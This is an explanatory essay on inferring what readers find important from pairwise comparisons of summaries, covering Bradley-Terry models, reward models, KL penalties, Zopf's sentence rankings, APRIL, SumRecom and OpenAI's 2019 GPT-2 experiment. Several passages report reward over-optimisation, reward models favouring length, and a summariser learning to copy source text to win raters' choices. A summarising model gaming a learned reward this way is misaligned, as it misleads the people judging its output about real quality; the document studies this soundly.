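# Learning what people find important from pairwise comparisons of summaries

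## Salience, comparisons and reference summaries

Summarising a longer text means deciding what to keep, which is a judgement about what matters in it. Since the late 2010s, researchers have trained language models to summarise by showing people two candidate summaries and asking which is better. They fit a scoring model to the answers, then adjust the summariser until its output scores well. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) counts summarisation among the early breakthroughs of RLHF, before ChatGPT made the technique famous.

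The same choices, collected from enough readers, might also show which information people find important. But a reader can prefer a text for reasons other than the importance of its information, such as because it is longer, better written or easier to check against the source.

### Salience depends on the reader

Sparck Jones (1998), in *Automatic summarising*, defined a summary as a reduction of a source text by selecting or generalising "on what is important in the source". Most of the difficulty in applying this definition is deciding what is important. Salience is how important someone judges a piece of information in a source to be for a given reader and purpose. It cannot be judged without specifying both.

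Take an invented news item:

> The river bridge in Harwick will close on Monday for six weeks after inspectors found cracks in two supports. The 41 bus will take a detour that adds 20 minutes. The council expects repairs to cost £3 million.

A commuter needs to know the closing date and the detour. A councillor preparing for a budget meeting needs to know about the £3 million cost. An engineer who looks after a bridge of the same design in another town wants to know about the cracks but not the bus. Even one person's ranking can change with their purpose. When the commuter is deciding next month how to vote in the council election, they may care more about the cost than the detour.

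The length limit also affects which facts a summary includes. Six words leave room for little more than "Harwick bridge closes Monday for repairs", but with twenty, the writer can also mention the detour. So if a short summary omits a fact, we learn only that the writer ranked something else above it, perhaps not by much.

Sparck Jones sorted these influences into input factors (what the source is like), purpose factors (the situation, the audience and the use) and output factors (such as format and style). She considered the purpose factors most important, complained that researchers often failed to state them, and called the idea of a general-purpose summary an "ignis fatuus", or will-o'-the-wisp. This matters for comparisons because a rater asked which of two summaries is "better", with no reader or purpose specified, will assume one without saying so.

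Peyrard (2018), in *A Simple Theoretical Model of Importance for Summarization*, put part of this into a formula. It treats a text as a bundle of small pieces of information. Each piece *i* has a prominence *d<sub>i</sub>* in the source and a familiarity *k<sub>i</sub>* to the reader, and its importance is proportional to

$$\frac{d_i^{\alpha}}{k_i^{\beta}}$$

where α and β set how much weight prominence and novelty get. Suppose the closure, the cracks, the detour and the cost have prominences of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and both weights are 1. For a newcomer who knows nothing of the matter, all four familiarities are equal and the closure takes 40% of the total importance. A resident who has already seen the closure signs might have familiarities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The closure then falls to about 9% and the cracks rise to 46%, though the article is the same.

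The formula also suggests when people should disagree. If a few pieces hold nearly all the importance, there are few good summaries, but if the importance is spread evenly, there are many, and two sensible people can write quite different ones. The formula's treatment of a reader's interests is awkward, though. Peyrard lowers *k* for topics that interest the reader, so a single number covers both "does not know this" and "wants to hear about this". Someone who sees only which facts a reader picks cannot tell those apart.

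### Two kinds of human evidence

A reference summary is a human-written summary that serves as an example to imitate or a standard to compare with. It is rich evidence of what one person finds important, because the writer had to choose from the whole source within a length limit. But reference summaries take a long time to write. Zopf (2018), in *Estimating Summary Quality with Pairwise Preferences*, cites a report that each one for a 2005 research competition took five hours. A reference summary also doesn't show why the writer left a fact out. The writer may have thought it trivial, assumed that everyone knew it, or run out of room.

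In a pairwise comparison, a rater chooses the better or more important of two texts. This takes little effort, and a person who could not write a good summary may still recognise one. But each choice gives very little information, and only about the two texts compared. If neither summary mentions a detail from the source, repeated comparisons between them cannot show whether readers wanted it.

The wording of the question also matters. Zopf showed raters two sentences from the source documents and asked which contained more important information, then used the answers to rank the sentences. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a summariser on Reddit posts and asked raters which of two whole summaries was better. Zopf's question was meant to measure salience, whereas OpenAI's measures the overall quality of a summary, which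 includes salience.

### Learning from reference summaries

The standard way to use reference summaries for training is imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning. A language model writes a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. Imitation adjusts the model to give high probability to the tokens that the human writer used. For a source *x* and a reference summary *y* with tokens *y*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>2</sub> and so on, training minimises the loss

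$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}).$$

In words: at each position, charge the model more the less probability it gave to the human's choice.

The weakness of this loss is that it depends only on the probability the model gives each reference word. Suppose the reference begins "Harwick bridge closes Monday". If the model gives "closes" a probability of 0.2 and "shuts" 0.8 at the third word, the loss for that word is −log 0.2, or about 1.6. If it gives "Monday" 0.2 and "Tuesday" 0.8 at the fourth word, the loss for that word is the same, even though "shuts" is a harmless synonym and "Tuesday" would send people to a closed bridge.

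Stiennon and colleagues point out that the training objective does not distinguish between making up facts and choosing one synonym over another. They add that imitation pushes a model to reproduce bad reference summaries along with good ones. The model is also trained to continue human text, but in use it has to continue its own, which can drift into kinds of text that were not in its training data.

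Reference summaries are also used to evaluate new summaries. ROUGE, for decades the usual automatic score, counts how many words or short word sequences from the reference summaries appear in the new one. Because it only matches words, it can score a false summary above a true one. Against the reference "Harwick bridge closes Monday for six weeks", the false summary "Harwick bridge closes Tuesday for six weeks" matches six words of seven. The true summary "From Monday the Harwick crossing shuts for a month and a half" matches three. Zopf recounts a demonstration in which a program strung together frequent word pairs from the source documents. The resulting list was not a summary, but it got a higher ROUGE recall score than human writers did.

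The Pyramid method comes closer to measuring salience. Several people write reference summaries of the same source, and annotators match units of content across these summaries, even when the wording differs. Each unit gets a weight equal to the number of reference summaries that contain it. If four people summarise the bridge story, and all four mention the closure but only one mentions the cost, the closure gets a weight of 4 and the cost a weight of 1. Annotators then score a new summary by adding up the weights of the units it contains. Each writer in effect votes for the units they include, so the score measures coverage, which is how much of the source's important information a summary contains. The method is slow because annotators must go through every new summary by hand, and four other writers could produce different weights.

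### From choices to scores

Pairwise choices still have to be combined into a ranking, even though raters disagree and nobody can compare every pair. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item a score and uses the scores to calculate the probability that one item is chosen over another. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo developed it for chess in the 1920s, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, collect some two dozen ways of deriving it, the most intuitive of which starts from odds.

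The odds that *i* beats *j* are the probability that *i* wins divided by the probability that *j* wins. Now assume that odds multiply along a chain:

$$\text{odds}(i,k) = \text{odds}(i,j) \times \text{odds}(j,k).$$

Everything else follows. Pick any item as a yardstick and let the score *s<sub>i</sub>* be the odds that *i* beats it. To get from *i* to *j*, go through the yardstick: the odds that *i* beats the yardstick are *s<sub>i</sub>*, and the odds that the yardstick beats *j* are 1/*s<sub>j</sub>*. So the odds that *i* beats *j* are *s<sub>i</sub>*/*s<sub>j</sub>*, and turning odds back into a probability gives

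$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}.$$

Suppose raters choose summary S1 over S2 in 8 of 10 comparisons, and S2 over S3 in 3 of 4. The odds are 4 to 1 for S1 over S2 and 3 to 1 for S2 over S3, so scores of 12, 3 and 1 fit both results exactly. The model then predicts that S1 beats S3 with odds of 12 to 1 (4 × 3), a probability of 12/13, or about 92%, even though raters never compared the two.

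The 92% prediction rests on only fourteen choices, so it is less reliable than it looks. Had S2 won only 2 of its 4 comparisons with S3, the prediction would have been 80%. Had S2 won all 4, S3 would have had no wins at all, its estimated score would have fallen to zero, and the prediction would have risen to 100%. Hamilton and colleagues state the general condition for finite estimates: for every way of splitting the items into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other.

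The chain assumption can also be wrong. Raters might prefer S1 to S2 because it reads better, S2 to S3 because it has the closing date, and S3 to S1 because it has the detour. No three scores can produce this cycle. Giving each text a single score assumes that people judge along one scale, and whether they do is an empirical question. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls Bradley–Terry a "modeling assumption".

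The scores are also relative. Multiplying 12, 3 and 1 by the same positive number leaves every prediction unchanged, so a high score doesn't show that a summary is good in absolute terms, and all three summaries could be terrible.

### The reward model

For training, it is convenient to take logarithms. Write *r<sub>i</sub>* for log *s<sub>i</sub>*. The formula becomes

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

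Taking logs turns ratios of scores into differences. In the example, the log scores are about 2.48, 1.10 and 0, and σ(2.48) is 12/13, as before.

A reward model is a network that reads a source *x* and a summary *y* and outputs such a number, *r*(*x*, *y*). To train it, Stiennon and colleagues minimise

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

averaged over all the comparisons. This is Bradley–Terry again: the quantity inside the logarithm is the probability that the model assigned to the rater's actual choice. If the scores put S1 ahead of S3 by 2.48 and the rater picks S1, the loss is 0.08. If the rater picks S3, it is 2.56, and training pulls the scores together.

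The classical model fits a separate score for each item, so an item that nobody compared has no score. The reward model instead computes the score from the text, so it can score a summary that no rater has seen. It can do this only by learning features that were associated with winning in the training comparisons. If longer summaries tended to win, the model can reduce its loss by giving longer summaries higher scores.

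### Reward minus KL penalty

With a reward model in hand, reinforcement learning trains the summariser. It writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts probability towards whatever scored well. In Stiennon and colleagues' setup the reward for a summary *y* of a source *x* is

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The first part is the reward model's estimate of how good raters would find the summary. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, compares the summary's probability under the model in training with its probability under the starting model, which was trained by imitation. If training has made a summary 20 times more likely, the logarithm of that ratio is about 3, and with β at 0.1 the penalty lowers the reward by 0.3. The average of this logarithm over the new model's summaries is the KL divergence,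 a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A larger β keeps the summariser closer to the starting model.

According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the summariser from collapsing onto one kind of output. It also keeps the summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on, because the model's scores are unreliable for other summaries. Without the penalty, the summariser can over-optimise, so that the learned reward keeps rising while human judgements of the output get worse. A later method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

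Two features of this objective limit what anyone can infer about salience from the trained summariser. The reward is a single score for the whole summary, so it doesn't show which facts raised the score. The starting model also learned from reference summaries, and it will keep selecting the same kinds of facts unless the reward is strong enough to change that. If the trained model leaves out the cost of the bridge, the reason might be the comparisons or the reference summaries.

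### Training a summariser and measuring importance

Building a summariser whose output people prefer is a different project from finding out what people think is important. Success at the first is not success at the second, though the two are easy to confuse because they use the same data and much of the same mathematics.

A model could select the same facts as its predecessor and still win 70% of comparisons by making fewer errors and writing clearer sentences. Stiennon and colleagues had raters score coverage, accuracy and coherence separately, and an advantage on any of these can win a comparison. They also treat length as a confounder, because a longer summary can include more. Lambert describes preference training in current language models as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. If that is right, a win rate is weak evidence about content selection unless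 the comparison controls for style.

Direct attempts to measure salience give further reason for caution. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) had 13 language models summarise documents at lengths from 10 to 200 words and tracked which questions the summaries could still answer as they got shorter. The models were extremely consistent from one run to the next, but the priorities implied by their summaries correlated only weakly with experts' ratings of the same questions, even though people find these models quite usable as summarisers. The best model's correlation was 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.22 for a baseline that selected content at random.

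The experts' ratings were not a reliable standard either. They correlated with one another at 0.60 for meeting transcripts and only 0.16 for the discussion sections of astrophysics papers. The experts also rated types of question for a whole genre rather than choosing facts from a particular document, and the study warns that such ratings may not match how people write summaries.

Peyrard and West (2020), in *KLearn*, used Peyrard's formula in reverse to infer what readers already know from the content that summaries keep and drop. They tested the results by scoring news summaries and comparing the ranking with Pyramid scores. Inference from reference summaries alone gave a rank correlation of 0.295, and inference from pairs of summaries ordered by human scores gave 0.285. The best baseline, which used word frequencies in Wikipedia as a stand-in for common knowledge, got 0.242. Both kinds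 of evidence therefore contain some signal about importance, in roughly equal amounts on this test, but neither explains most of the variation in what people counted as important.

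## Ranking content by importance from small sets of comparisons

Inferring what people find important from finished summaries, as Peyrard and West did, is indirect, and the writers were also considering things like length and readability. Asking people directly seems simpler, but a full ranking could take thousands of questions, more than anyone will answer. Two projects at the Technical University of Darmstadt tackled this problem in 2018. Markus Zopf had raters compare single sentences and turned their choices into one ranking per topic. Yang Gao, Christian Meyer and Iryna Gurevych had a single reader compare whole summaries, then built a summary for that reader.

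### Two hundred choices per topic

Zopf used eight news topics, four from the 2004 Document Understanding Conference (DUC) and four from the 2009 Text Analysis Conference (TAC), both of which ran summarisation competitions. Each topic has ten source articles, from which Zopf drew 200 random pairs of sentences for raters to compare by importance.

A DUC 2004 topic has about 265 sentences on average, which makes nearly 35,000 possible pairs, so the 200 pairs the raters saw were roughly 0.6% of the total. A random sample of this size misses more than a fifth of the sentences, and most of the others appear only once or twice. The Bradley–Terry model can't rank sentences well from so few comparisons, since any sentence that lost its only comparison would score zero.

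Zopf's remedy was to spread each choice to similar sentences. Ten articles about one event repeat each other a lot, so a judgement about one sentence should carry over to its near-copies. Suppose a rater prefers "The bridge will close on Monday" to "The 41 bus will take a detour". Another article has a sentence that is 0.7 similar to the first, and a third article has one that is 0.5 similar to the second. The method then records:

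- a full win for the closure sentence over the detour sentence
- 0.7 of a win for the closure sentence's near-copy over the detour sentence
- 0.35 of a win (0.7 × 0.5) for one near-copy over the other.

Similarity here is based only on shared words, and one of its two components gives extra weight to distinctive ones. This is crude because sentences can share nearly every word and still contradict each other, as do "The bridge will close on Monday" and "The bridge will not close on Monday."

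The next step fits the Bradley–Terry scores to this enlarged table of wins. Every sentence starts with the same score, and the program then repeatedly replaces each score *v<sub>i</sub>* with

$$v_i \leftarrow \frac{\text{wins}_i}{\sum_{j \neq i} \dfrac{n_{ij}}{v_i + v_j}}$$

where *n<sub>ij</sub>* is the number of comparisons between sentences *i* and *j*. A strong opponent makes the denominator smaller, so beating a strong sentence counts for more than beating a weak one. Say the closure sentence beats the detour sentence in 3 of 4 comparisons, and the detour sentence beats the cost sentence in 3 of 4. From equal scores of a third each, one pass gives 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. A second pass, rescaled to add up to 1, gives 0.59, 0.29 and 0.12. The scores settle at 0.69, 0.23 and 0.08, which is the 9 : 3 : 1 ratio that fits both results exactly.

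To score a summary, the method matches each of its sentences to the most similar source sentence and gives it that sentence's score. It then averages these scores, weighted by each sentence's share of the summary's characters. To penalize repetition, it gives each copy of a sentence that appears twice only half the score. Because the result is an average, adding a true and useful but less important sentence lowers it, and no summary could beat one containing only the top-scoring sentence. This does little harm when all summaries are the same length, as in a competition with a length limit, but it makes the method a bad way to compare summaries of different lengths.

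### Agreement with human scores

The competitions had already collected human scores for many machine-written summaries. These scores covered only information content, not grammar or style. Zopf took pairs of summaries with different human scores and checked how often the new method ordered them as the human scores did, which random guessing would do 50% of the time.

| Basis for scoring the summaries | DUC 2004 | TAC 2009 |
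|---|---|---|
| Best ROUGE variant | 65.1% | 67.4% |
| 200 human comparisons per topic | 67.3% | 68.8% |
| 200 human comparisons plus 200 simulated from reference summaries | 72.2% | 68.2% |
| 1,000 comparisons simulated from reference summaries, no human ones | 71.6% | 64.4% |
| Pyramid method | not available | 71.5% |

In Zopf's table of results, the best ROUGE variant is ROUGE-1, which counts single words, on DUC 2004 and ROUGE-4, which counts four-word sequences, on TAC 2009, although the paper's text names other variants. Comparing against the best variant in each competition is fairly generous to ROUGE, because nobody would know in advance which one to use. The sentence comparisons still beat the best variant, but by only 2.2 points on DUC 2004 and 1.4 points on TAC 2009. With four topics in each competition, a lead of 1.4 points could easily disappear on different topics.

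The saving in effort is much more convincing. The 200 comparisons took about 53 minutes per topic, or 16 seconds each. ROUGE needs about four reference summaries per topic to be reasonably reliable, and those take about 20 hours to write. Zopf found that agreement on the TAC topics was still rising at 200 comparisons, so another hour of work might have widened the gap.

The TAC data allowed a more direct test, because annotators had marked which Pyramid content units individual sentences contained, so the sentences could also be ranked by Pyramid weight. Zopf's ranking put 72.7% of sentence pairs in the same order as the Pyramid ranking, compared with 68.3% without the spreading step. Spreading helps when choices are few and noisy, but it makes the ranking less accurate when they are clean. When Zopf generated the comparisons from the Pyramid weights themselves, the fit recovered 98.7% of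 the order without spreading and 94.1% with it.

An hour of one person's comparisons recovers a fair amount of what several careful summary writers agree on. However, the raters had no stated reader or purpose in mind, so the ranking isn't tailored to any particular audience. Zopf left it to later work to test whether a large crowd of raters could do the job.

### Comparisons without raters

The best DUC 2004 result in the table uses both human comparisons and comparisons that Zopf simulated from existing reference summaries. Zopf scored each source sentence by its similarity to the closest sentence in any reference summary, then treated the higher-scoring sentence in each pair as the more important one. Adding 200 of these simulated pairs to the human ones raised agreement from 67.3% to 72.2%.

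On DUC 2004, 1,000 simulated pairs with no human choices, made by matching words against reference summaries, did better than the human choices alone. This is a little awkward, because the method is meant to work without reference summaries. The simulated pairs also did better than ROUGE, which matches words against the same reference summaries. Some of the method's success must therefore come from ranking the source sentences and scoring summaries against that ranking, regardless of where the choices come from.

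On TAC 2009, adding the simulated pairs made the results slightly worse, and the simulated pairs alone scored below ROUGE. Pairs simulated from Pyramid weights were more useful there. Adding 200 of them to the human choices gave 70.7%, and adding pairs from both sources gave 71.7%. But Pyramid annotation is the most expensive option, and it scored 71.5% by itself.

A simulated comparison can contain only the judgements about importance that were in the reference summary. Omissions also count as judgements against the content, so in nearly every pair the simulated rater will reject whatever the reference writers left out, even if they left it out for lack of room.

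*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) uses the same trick to train a summariser of Reddit posts. It labels a stronger model's summaries as preferred and the summariser's own as rejected, and repeats this as the summariser improves. The reward model trained on these labels got better at predicting human choices over successive rounds. However, the stronger model had learned from human comparisons, so the method still relied on them indirectly.

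### What a sentence's score leaves out

A sentence's importance depends on what else the summary includes, so one fixed score per sentence can't capture it. For a commuter in Harwick, "The detour adds 20 minutes" is of little use alone, because the commuter doesn't know what is closed, but it matters much more after "The river bridge closes on Monday". "From Monday the crossing is shut" is important alone but adds nothing after the bridge sentence, because it repeats the same news.

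Zopf's repetition penalty covers only part of this. It applies to word pairs that occur more than once, and the two closure sentences share no word pairs, so both would receive full scores.

Zopf (2019), in *Towards Context-free Information Importance Estimation*, defends the general approach. Zopf argues that older methods rely on signals that only correlate with importance, and that a model should instead use knowledge of the world. The dissertation also discusses defining the importance of information as its effect on the recipient's behaviour or the course of their life. This definition is attractive, but it makes the problem above harder to avoid. For example, how news of a detour changes a commuter's behaviour depends on whether they already know that the bridge is closed.

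More recent systems handle overlap better. Roy, Capponi and Goyal (2026), in *PREFER*, build summaries of product reviews for individual shoppers, learning from each shopper's ratings which aspects of a product they care about. Their program adds one review sentence at a time, choosing the sentence *j* with the highest

$$\lambda \cdot \text{relevance}_j - (1-\lambda) \cdot \max_{i \in S} \text{overlap}(i,j)$$

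where *S* is the set of sentences already chosen and λ sets the balance. Overlap here compares numerical representations of meaning, so it can catch a paraphrase. In a human study, people preferred summaries tailored to a scenario over generic ones in 69.9% of comparisons. But overlap in this formula can never be negative. One sentence can make another less valuable and never more so, and the detour sentence gets no credit for following the closure.

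Asking people to compare whole summaries looks like the obvious way round this, since the rater sees all the facts together.

### Ten questions for one reader

In *APRIL*, Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (2018) built a system in which the rater is also the person the summary is for. They expanded it in *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation* (2019), where they argue that a single model can't serve everybody, since the fact that Lee Harvey Oswald shot President Kennedy matters more in a summary about the assassination than in one about Kennedy's childhood.

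A personal summariser has to learn from very few answers. Structured Prediction from Partial Information (SPPI), an earlier method that the team adapted for comparison, needed hundreds of thousands of rounds on other language tasks. It uses each answer for one small adjustment, then discards it. APRIL keeps the answers and works in two phases.

The first phase involves the reader. The program prepares thousands of candidate summaries of up to 100 words by stringing together random sentences from the articles. It shows the reader two candidates, records the choice and updates a Bradley–Terry model, then repeats this about ten times. Because it can't give 5,000 candidates separate scores on the basis of ten answers, the model scores them by their features, mainly the word pairs they contain:

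$$\hat{U}(y) = (1-\beta)\,h(y) + \beta\, w \cdot \phi(y).$$

Here φ(*y*) is a list of 200 numbers describing the summary, *w* is the list of weights that the answers determine, and *h*(*y*) is a ready-made formula that rewards covering the source and penalises repetition. The number β sets how much the answers count.

The second phase needs no input from the reader. A reinforcement learning program practises writing summaries, at each step either adding a source sentence or stopping. Once it stops, it receives a reward based on how the summary ranks among the candidates under the learned scores. In the 2019 version, the simpler of two learning programs wrote 3,000 practice summaries in about half a minute, all from the same ten answers.

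Much of the ranking's quality comes from the ready-made formula *h*. In simulations for the 2018 paper, Gao and colleagues ranked the candidates by the answers alone. After ten questions, none of their ways of choosing pairs beat the formula with no questions. Ten comparisons can adjust a decent general estimate of importance, but they are far too few to build one from scratch.

The whole-summary approach also loses some of its advantage here, because the reader judges the facts together but the learned part of the score, *w* · φ(*y*), is a sum over features of the summary. If a reader picks a summary because the detour makes sense after the closure, the model can only give more weight to the words about the detour and the words about the closure, which discards the information about how the two facts fit together.

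### When readers choose the "wrong" summary

To simulate readers realistically, including their mistakes, Gao and colleagues ran a study with 12 people from their university. Each participant read two background texts on a topic, then picked the summary with more important information from each of ten pairs. They also marked every important word pair in five other summaries, which is how an earlier interactive system collected feedback.

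Participants rated comparing summaries 3.8 out of 5 for ease of use, against 2.4 for marking word pairs. A comparison took 43 seconds on average, and marking up a summary took 102. The time difference overstates the advantage of comparisons, because participants marked about seven word pairs per summary, each identifying specific content, while a comparison records only one choice without the reason for it.

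The study also tested whether people choose more reliably when the summaries differ more in quality. It scored each summary's quality from 0 to 10 using ROUGE against reference summaries. Participants' choices agreed with these scores more often as the gap in scores grew. In one pair with a gap of about 1 point, 7 of the 12 participants chose the higher-scoring summary, while all 12 did in another pair with a gap of about 5 points.

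A logistic curve fits this pattern:

$$P(\text{reader prefers } y_i \text{ to } y_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(U_i - U_j)/m}}$$

where *U* is the quality score and *m* sets how error-prone the reader is. The best fit was *m* = 2.14. With a gap of 1 point, the reader picks the higher-scoring summary about 61% of the time, rising to 80% for 3 points and 91% for 5. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with quality scores divided by *m* in place of the log scores.

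Calling the other choices errors is questionable. The scale comes from ROUGE, so a reader who disagrees with the reference writers counts as mistaken, even though APRIL's purpose is to account for differences between readers. When the 12 participants split 7 to 5, the five may have made a mistake or wanted to know something else, and the study can't distinguish the two. The problem also appeared in a later test by Gao and colleagues on articles about John Lennon. On average, the summaries built from readers' answers scored worse on the ROUGE scale than the summary built without them, but four of seven readers still preferred their own. The team attributed this to a mismatch between ROUGE and readers' judgements.

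### Choosing the next pair

When a program can ask only ten questions, its choice of questions ought to matter. Choosing questions based on earlier answers is called active learning. In 2018 Gao and colleagues had the program ask about the summaries whose value it was least sure of. They tested this on simulated readers whose "true" preferences followed ROUGE, and measured how well the learned ranking of candidates matched the true one. With 100 questions and a reader who never made mistakes, the rank correlation was 0.587, compared with 0.377 for random pairs. A very error-prone reader removed most of the benefit: the correlation was 0.331 with active learning, 0.309 with random pairs and 0.304 with the ready-made formula alone. The real readers in the later study fall between these extremes. Their *m* would be about 0.64 on the 2018 scale. For a simulated reader with an *m* of 0.3, the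 correlation was 0.467 with active learning and 0.339 with random pairs.

The 2019 rule is different. One summary in each pair is the one that the reader has just seen in the previous round, and only the other is new. Ten questions then require reading 11 summaries instead of 20. For the new one, the team tried mixtures of four criteria:

- a large predicted difference in quality from the old summary
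- content as unlike the old summary's as possible
- similarity to other candidates, to avoid oddities
- uncertainty about the summary's value.

The best mixture gave most weight to differences in content and none to the predicted difference in quality. Differences in content alone did almost exactly as well, so the researchers used only those.

Gao and colleagues suggest that this works partly because summaries with different content tend to differ more in quality, which makes the reader's answers more reliable. That may be some of it, but if reliability were the main reason, the predicted difference in quality should have earned some weight too. The mathematics of the model points elsewhere. For a logistic model like theirs, a standard measure of how much one answer teaches about the weights is proportional to

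$$p(1-p)\,\lVert \phi(y_i) - \phi(y_j) \rVert^2$$

where *p* is the probability that the reader picks the first summary. The first factor is largest when the reader is torn: 0.25 for an exact tie, and only about 0.08 for a gap of 5 points. The second factor grows as the contents diverge. The most useful question therefore offers two summaries with very different content that the reader values about equally, such as one with the closing date and one with the cost. An easy question gets a reliable answer that the program could have predicted anyway.

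Later work has refined how questions are chosen. Simpson, Gao and Gurevych (2019), in *Interactive Text Ranking with Bayesian Optimisation*, focused the reader's comparisons on promising candidates instead of trying to rank them all. Their method significantly outperformed earlier interactive methods. This suits a search for one good summary, but it reveals less about which facts the reader would rank lowest. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that the usual criteria, borrowed from the classical design of experiments, don't suit preference learning, and report that their own rules need fewer labels. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) tested a faster way to pick questions, using the choices of one randomly selected rater of Reddit summaries, and found that it performed about as well as a slower method.

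The benefit of choosing pairs carefully depends on how much the model already knows. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found that random pairs waste effort when human labels are scarce, and that choosing pairs adaptively brings significant gains. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no gain when training modern language models of up to 7 billion parameters with an online form of DPO, and its selection step took about 20 times as long as random choice. That result is weak evidence about APRIL's situation, because other models supplied the labels, the aim was general behaviour such as helpfulness, and the one selection rule tested favoured pairs with a large predicted difference, which the formula above suggests are often poor questions. A program with only ten answers from a new user has far more to gain from choosing pairs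 well.

### Did readers get their own summary?

In the 2018 paper's human evaluation, seven people unanimously preferred APRIL's summaries to SPPI's on three topics. This shows that APRIL is a better learner, but because both systems had learned from a simulated reader that followed ROUGE, it doesn't show that anyone got a summary suited to them.

In 2019, Gao and colleagues had seven real readers answer ten questions on each of three topics. For each topic, each reader then chose between a summary built from their answers and one built with no questions. Readers chose the personal summary 6 of 7 times on one topic, 5 of 7 on another and 4 of 7 on the Lennon articles, or 15 of 21 in total. Choosing at random would give at least 15 about 4% of the time, and the 21 choices came from only seven people, so this is encouraging but weak evidence.

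The user study also leaves open whether the program learned what this particular reader cared about or just which sentences nearly anyone would throw out. The candidate summaries were random strings of sentences, and some were dreadful (one included radio and television listings), so the program might have learned a lot that applied to most readers. A comparison with a summary built from another reader's answers would distinguish the two, but the study didn't include one. In a second experiment, seven people compared six of these APRIL summaries, most of which must have been shaped by someone else's answers, with summaries from SPPI. They preferred APRIL's 82% and 75% of the time on two topics and split evenly on the third. This suggests that much of what the program learned from ten answers was useful to other people too.

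### Comparing concepts

Ghodratnama and Zakershahrak (2024) object in *SumRecom* that comparing summaries defeats their purpose. People want a summary so they can read less, but APRIL makes them read 11 poor ones first. In SumRecom, the reader compares concepts instead, such as "cancer treatment" and "cancer symptoms". Even 100 sentences with four concepts each produce 79,800 possible pairs, so the program groups similar concepts, starts with comparisons between very different ones and gradually moves to more similar ones. It fits a Bradley–Terry model to the answers and generates candidate summaries within the length limit from sentences that contain the highest-scoring concepts. Reinforcement learning then produces the final summary, as in APRIL.

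Fifteen crowd workers tried the method. Each answer took 13 seconds on average, and comparing whole summaries took 2.3 times as long. When offered a choice between the summary based on their own answers and four general ones, 83% chose their own, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

The automatic scores deserve less trust. Ghodratnama and Zakershahrak report that SumRecom beats APRIL on ROUGE for all three sets of news articles. But the APRIL scores they list are nearly identical to those Gao and colleagues published for APRIL before the user had answered any questions. After ten questions, APRIL's ROUGE-1 scores were 0.339, 0.361 and 0.388, nearly equal to SumRecom's 0.341, 0.372 and 0.382. One of SumRecom's scores also appears as 0.372 in one table and 0.572 in others. In addition, the simulated user in these tests gave the highest rating to any concept found in the reference summaries,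 which ROUGE also uses for scoring.

Concepts are quick to compare because they leave out most of the information. A reader who prefers "repair costs" to "bus routes" has chosen a topic without seeing the facts in the articles. If the repairs turn out to cost £300 and the bus isn't running, the same reader would presumably choose "bus routes" instead. The answers SumRecom collects are therefore better evidence of what readers are curious about than of which facts they would find important after reading them.

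## The 2019 OpenAI experiment that learned to copy

APRIL could only copy, because it built every summary out of whole source sentences. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI used people's choices to train a model that was free to write in its own words, but it still learned to copy. Raters much preferred its summaries to human-written ones. The researchers disagreed with the raters and tried to explain the result in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019).

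The OpenAI researchers started from GPT-2, a general language model trained to predict the next token of web pages. Their version had 774 million parameters (adjustable numbers), which is small by current standards. It had to summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and Reddit posts whose writers had added their own short summary after "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read").

### Four summaries at a time

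The program cut each source to 500 tokens, added "TL;DR:" at the end and let GPT-2 continue for up to 75 tokens. Raters working for Scale AI, a data-labelling company, read the source and picked the best of four continuations. Offering four instead of two let raters compare more summaries for each source they read.

The reward model then needs a version of Bradley–Terry for four options:

$$P(\text{rater picks } b) = \frac{e^{r_b}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}+e^{r_3}+e^{r_4}}.$$

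If the four summaries have scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, their predicted chances of being chosen are about 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. With only two options, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. Each choice shows that one summary beat the other three, but not how those three rank.

The model wrote about 2 million summaries during reinforcement learning, while people made about 60,000 choices, so the reward model scored roughly 33 summaries for each human choice.

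Ziegler and colleagues trained two main versions. The first was a general language model trained directly on human choices, without the reference summaries. Its KL penalty therefore kept it close to a model of ordinary web text. This discouraged gibberish but did little to discourage copying, because a sentence lifted from an article is already good English. The second version was first trained to imitate the reference summaries and then trained on human choices.

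### How much the models copied

OpenAI's blog post about the experiment, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), gives how many of each model's sentences were new. The table below converts those figures to the share copied whole. It also shows how many summaries, out of 30, the researchers themselves judged accurate, meaning that the source supported every statement.

| Version | Copied, Reddit | Copied, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
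|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 4% | 8% | 6 | 6 |
| Imitation only | 3% | 16% | 8 | 19 |
| Human choices only | 71% | 98% | 26 | 29 |
| Imitation, then human choices | 6% | 30% | 11 | 20 |
| Reference summaries | 1% | 3% | not judged | not judged |

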